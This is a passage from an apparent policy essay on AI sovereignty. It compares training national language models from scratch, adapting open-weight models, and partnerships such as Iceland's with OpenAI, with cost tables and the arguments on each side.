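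Chinese and American models in effect selected the answers that one European model learned from. *EuroLLM-22B* describes about 1.7 million synthetic mathematics examples in the last phase of pre-training. The developers had one Qwen model write the answers and another grade them, and kept only those that scored at least 9 out of 10. Google's Gemma 2 wrote multiple-choice questions from the same material. Gemma, Llama and Qwen models wrote further examples, and Qwen chose the best answer. The model that chose the instruction examples was also based on Gemma 2.

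This is fairly harmless for school mathematics, where correct answers are the same everywhere, but riskier for history or politics. Upperwal told The Guardian that India's defence ministry could not use DeepSeek, partly because the model's training data might include claims that Ladakh does not belong to India. A European model trained on DeepSeek's answers could pick up the same kind of bias. Developers can read the synthetic text but cannot trace its claims to a source, because Alibaba and Google have not published their training data.

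The table applies the four meanings of sovereignty from the earlier section to a model that a European public project has trained itself.

| Dependency | Ownership | Legal control | Ability to switch | Ability to build |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American chips | Kept | Kept | Only between American suppliers | Kept until the chips wear out |
| Open-source training software | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept, if the team can maintain its copy |
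| A published design such as Qwen3's | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Synthetic text from foreign models | Kept, within the licence terms | Kept over the model, not over the origin of the text | Kept while several good open models exist | Weakened, since each generation needs a better foreign teacher |

Almost nothing in the table undermines ownership or legal control. Chips and synthetic text do weaken the ability to build models, which is the main thing local training adds.

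### What else the money could buy

Adapting an open-weight model is the closest substitute for training one from scratch. Lu and colleagues list about 76,000 GPU hours for the 70-billion-parameter SEA-LION, roughly one eightieth of Apertus-70B's total. They list only 1,350 hours for a 9-billion-parameter version trained on about 200 billion tokens. If these were GPU hours, the chips would have had to run at more than twice their peak speed, by the earlier formula. The eight GPUs probably ran for 1,350 hours each, which makes 10,800 GPU hours.

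Computing is the smaller part of the cost here too. Taiwan's TAIDE, a model built on Llama with government and media text, was a $7.4 million project, according to Lawfare, an American website on law and national security.

| Option | Example | Cost | What it secures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training from scratch | Apertus-70B | About $7.7 million in computing | A documented model and the skills to build the next one |
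| Adapting an open-weight model | SEA-LION 70B | About $97,000 in computing | A model that the state can run, but no say in future base models |
| Publishing text and tests | Estonia's language resources | Close to €1 million a year | Better language in any model whose developer uses them |
| Public contracts | Latvian offices (invented) | €7.2 million a year | Quality and service for as long as the contract lasts |
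| Partnership with a laboratory | Iceland and OpenAI | Text, tests and volunteers' time | Better language in an assistant that people already use |

Published text and tests can improve every model at once, and nobody has to decide in advance which model will succeed. But the state cannot control who uses them or whether anyone does, and some communities may not want them used. Kayser-Bril reports fears that a model fluent in Romani could help police to eavesdrop on Roma. Tests also need people who know the language well, as the Icelandic audit of machine-translated tests showed.

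A contract gives a government more influence. If Latvia bought assistants for 30,000 public employees at €20 a month each, the supplier would earn €7.2 million a year. If a third of that remained after the cost of running the model, the €2.4 million would cover the €2 million assumed earlier for supporting a language. The contract could require a minimum score on a Latvian test and let officials refuse a new version that scored lower. Three companies hold most of the market, so a small country would have a weak bargaining position and would do better to buy jointly with other governments.

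Boston Consulting Group proposes vouchers that companies or citizens can spend on AI services, based on a South Korean trial, according to TechRadar's *Countries building national LLMs for AI sovereignty are doomed*. Vouchers would spread the use of AI faster than a national model would, but they would do little for a small language, since each buyer would pick the best assistant available, even if it worked best in English.

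### Iceland's partnership with OpenAI

Iceland, with fewer than 400,000 people, chose to make its language available to commercial laboratories. From 2019 to 2023 the government paid for a large collection of Icelandic text, translations, voice recordings and software. It covered the full cost of the core projects and half the eligible cost of companies' products that used the results. Nearly everything came out under licences that let any company use it for free.

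In May 2022 the president and the culture minister took these resources to American technology companies. The most successful meeting led to a collaboration between OpenAI and the Icelandic company Miðeind, which the Government of Iceland's *Head start for Icelandic* (2023) announced with the launch of GPT-4. OpenAI's *Government of Iceland* describes the method. Forty volunteers gave GPT-4 requests in Icelandic, then picked and corrected the best of its four answers to each. OpenAI used the corrections for further training. An earlier attempt to tune GPT-3 on 300,000 Icelandic examples had produced disappointing results. OpenAI says the new method works with just 100 examples, but acknowledges that GPT-4 still made grammatical and cultural mistakes after the first round.

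Icelanders then made text available to OpenAI, over 4 billion words by September 2024, which the company used from GPT-4 Turbo onwards. TildeOpen had only 1.7 billion distinct tokens of Icelandic, so an American company has probably trained on more Icelandic than a project supported by European public money.

The ministry reports that scores on Miðeind's tests gradually improved with each new GPT model. This doesn't prove that the partnership caused the gains, because the models were improving in other languages too. In 2025, the highest-ranked model on Miðeind's leaderboard came from Anthropic, which suggests that a company can do well in Icelandic without such a partnership, perhaps helped by Iceland's open data.

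Iceland gained a say in the training examples and a working relationship, but no control over prices, access or the next version. It has spread that risk somewhat through a second agreement, under which Anthropic gives hundreds of teachers access to Claude (Anthropic, 2025). The government also continues to pay for its own resources through its *Language Technology Programme for Icelandic 2024–2026*.

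Other language communities may find Iceland's partnership with OpenAI hard to copy. The ministry doubts whether the leading models can adequately support every language, and advises communities to first assess realistically what text, people and money they have. Iceland had spent years on all three before it approached OpenAI. It was also a useful test case for the company, which would be less interested in later countries offering the same experiment. Wales has followed with its own data agreement with OpenAI, having spent £2.5 million on Welsh language technology since 2018, according to Government Transformation's *New Welsh government language partnership with OpenAI*.

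### The dispute over state-trained models

Tzu Kit Chan, who advises the Malaysian government on AI, told The Guardian that governments building their own models "waste a ton of money" because the frontier moves so far and so fast. He would spend the money on stronger safety rules. He also bet that eight out of ten finance workers in Kuala Lumpur use ChatGPT or Gemini rather than a sovereign model. The Economist's *Nvidia’s lucrative new Artificial Intelligence customers are foreign governments* similarly argues that such projects will do little to reduce dependence on America.

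Leslie Teo of AI Singapore answers that SEA-LION is meant to complement the large commercial models. He says those models write stilted Khmer and suggest pork recipes to Malaysian users, and that building regional models makes governments "smart consumers" of foreign technology. Chan could win the bet about popularity without weakening this argument. But SEA-LION has relied on other developers' base models since its second version, so Teo's case supports adapting existing models at least as much as training new ones from scratch.

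A columnist in the Taipei Times (2025) argues for adapting existing models, because where a model was trained matters less if a country can run it locally, and the countries that gain most from a new technology are often those that use it best. Cyron and Jitsev, who make the fullest case for European frontier models, object that the supply of open weights could end. Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* offers some support for this concern, suggesting that the supply may be tightening and citing Meta's decision on its Muse Spark model and signals from Alibaba about Qwen.

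Critics can still argue that one good supplier is enough, because GLM 5.2, Nemotron 3 and new Qwen models all appeared with open weights in 2026.

Joshua Tan, who proposed the joint company, asked in October 2025 what would happen if the Americans "decide to turn it off". Eight months later the US government did so for two models. That made his concern seem better founded than Chan's confidence in products that had "already won the market". It did not show that a pooled public company could have replaced them, which is the harder part of his proposal.

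Supporters of national models also appeal to history. Features and Targets' *Against Comparative Advantage* notes that South Korea built the steelmaker POSCO despite having no apparent natural advantage in steel, and that by 1981 the World Bank considered POSCO the most efficient producer in the world. The example helps the case for industrial policy in general, but it fits language models less well, because a steelworks runs for decades and can sell abroad, while a Latvian model is outdated within a year or two and has few customers outside Latvia. It is also a single success, which is no guide to how many similar projects failed.

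Lu and colleagues make a more careful version of the argument. They write that a country that puts off learning to train models builds up a "capability debt", which makes it harder to catch up later, even if computing becomes cheaper. But the steps they recommend are modest. They suggest small training pilots and national tests to keep the option open, and adapting existing models where governments are short of money or experts. Several of them helped to build Apertus and SEA-LION, which gives weight to their advice against a full training run in every country.

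The argument that small countries should adapt open models leaves room for a few public teams to train from scratch, as long as others build on their work, as Singapore has done with Apertus and Portugal with EuroLLM. Adaptation depends on someone continuing to publish open models, and public projects are among the few developers whose funders can require publication.
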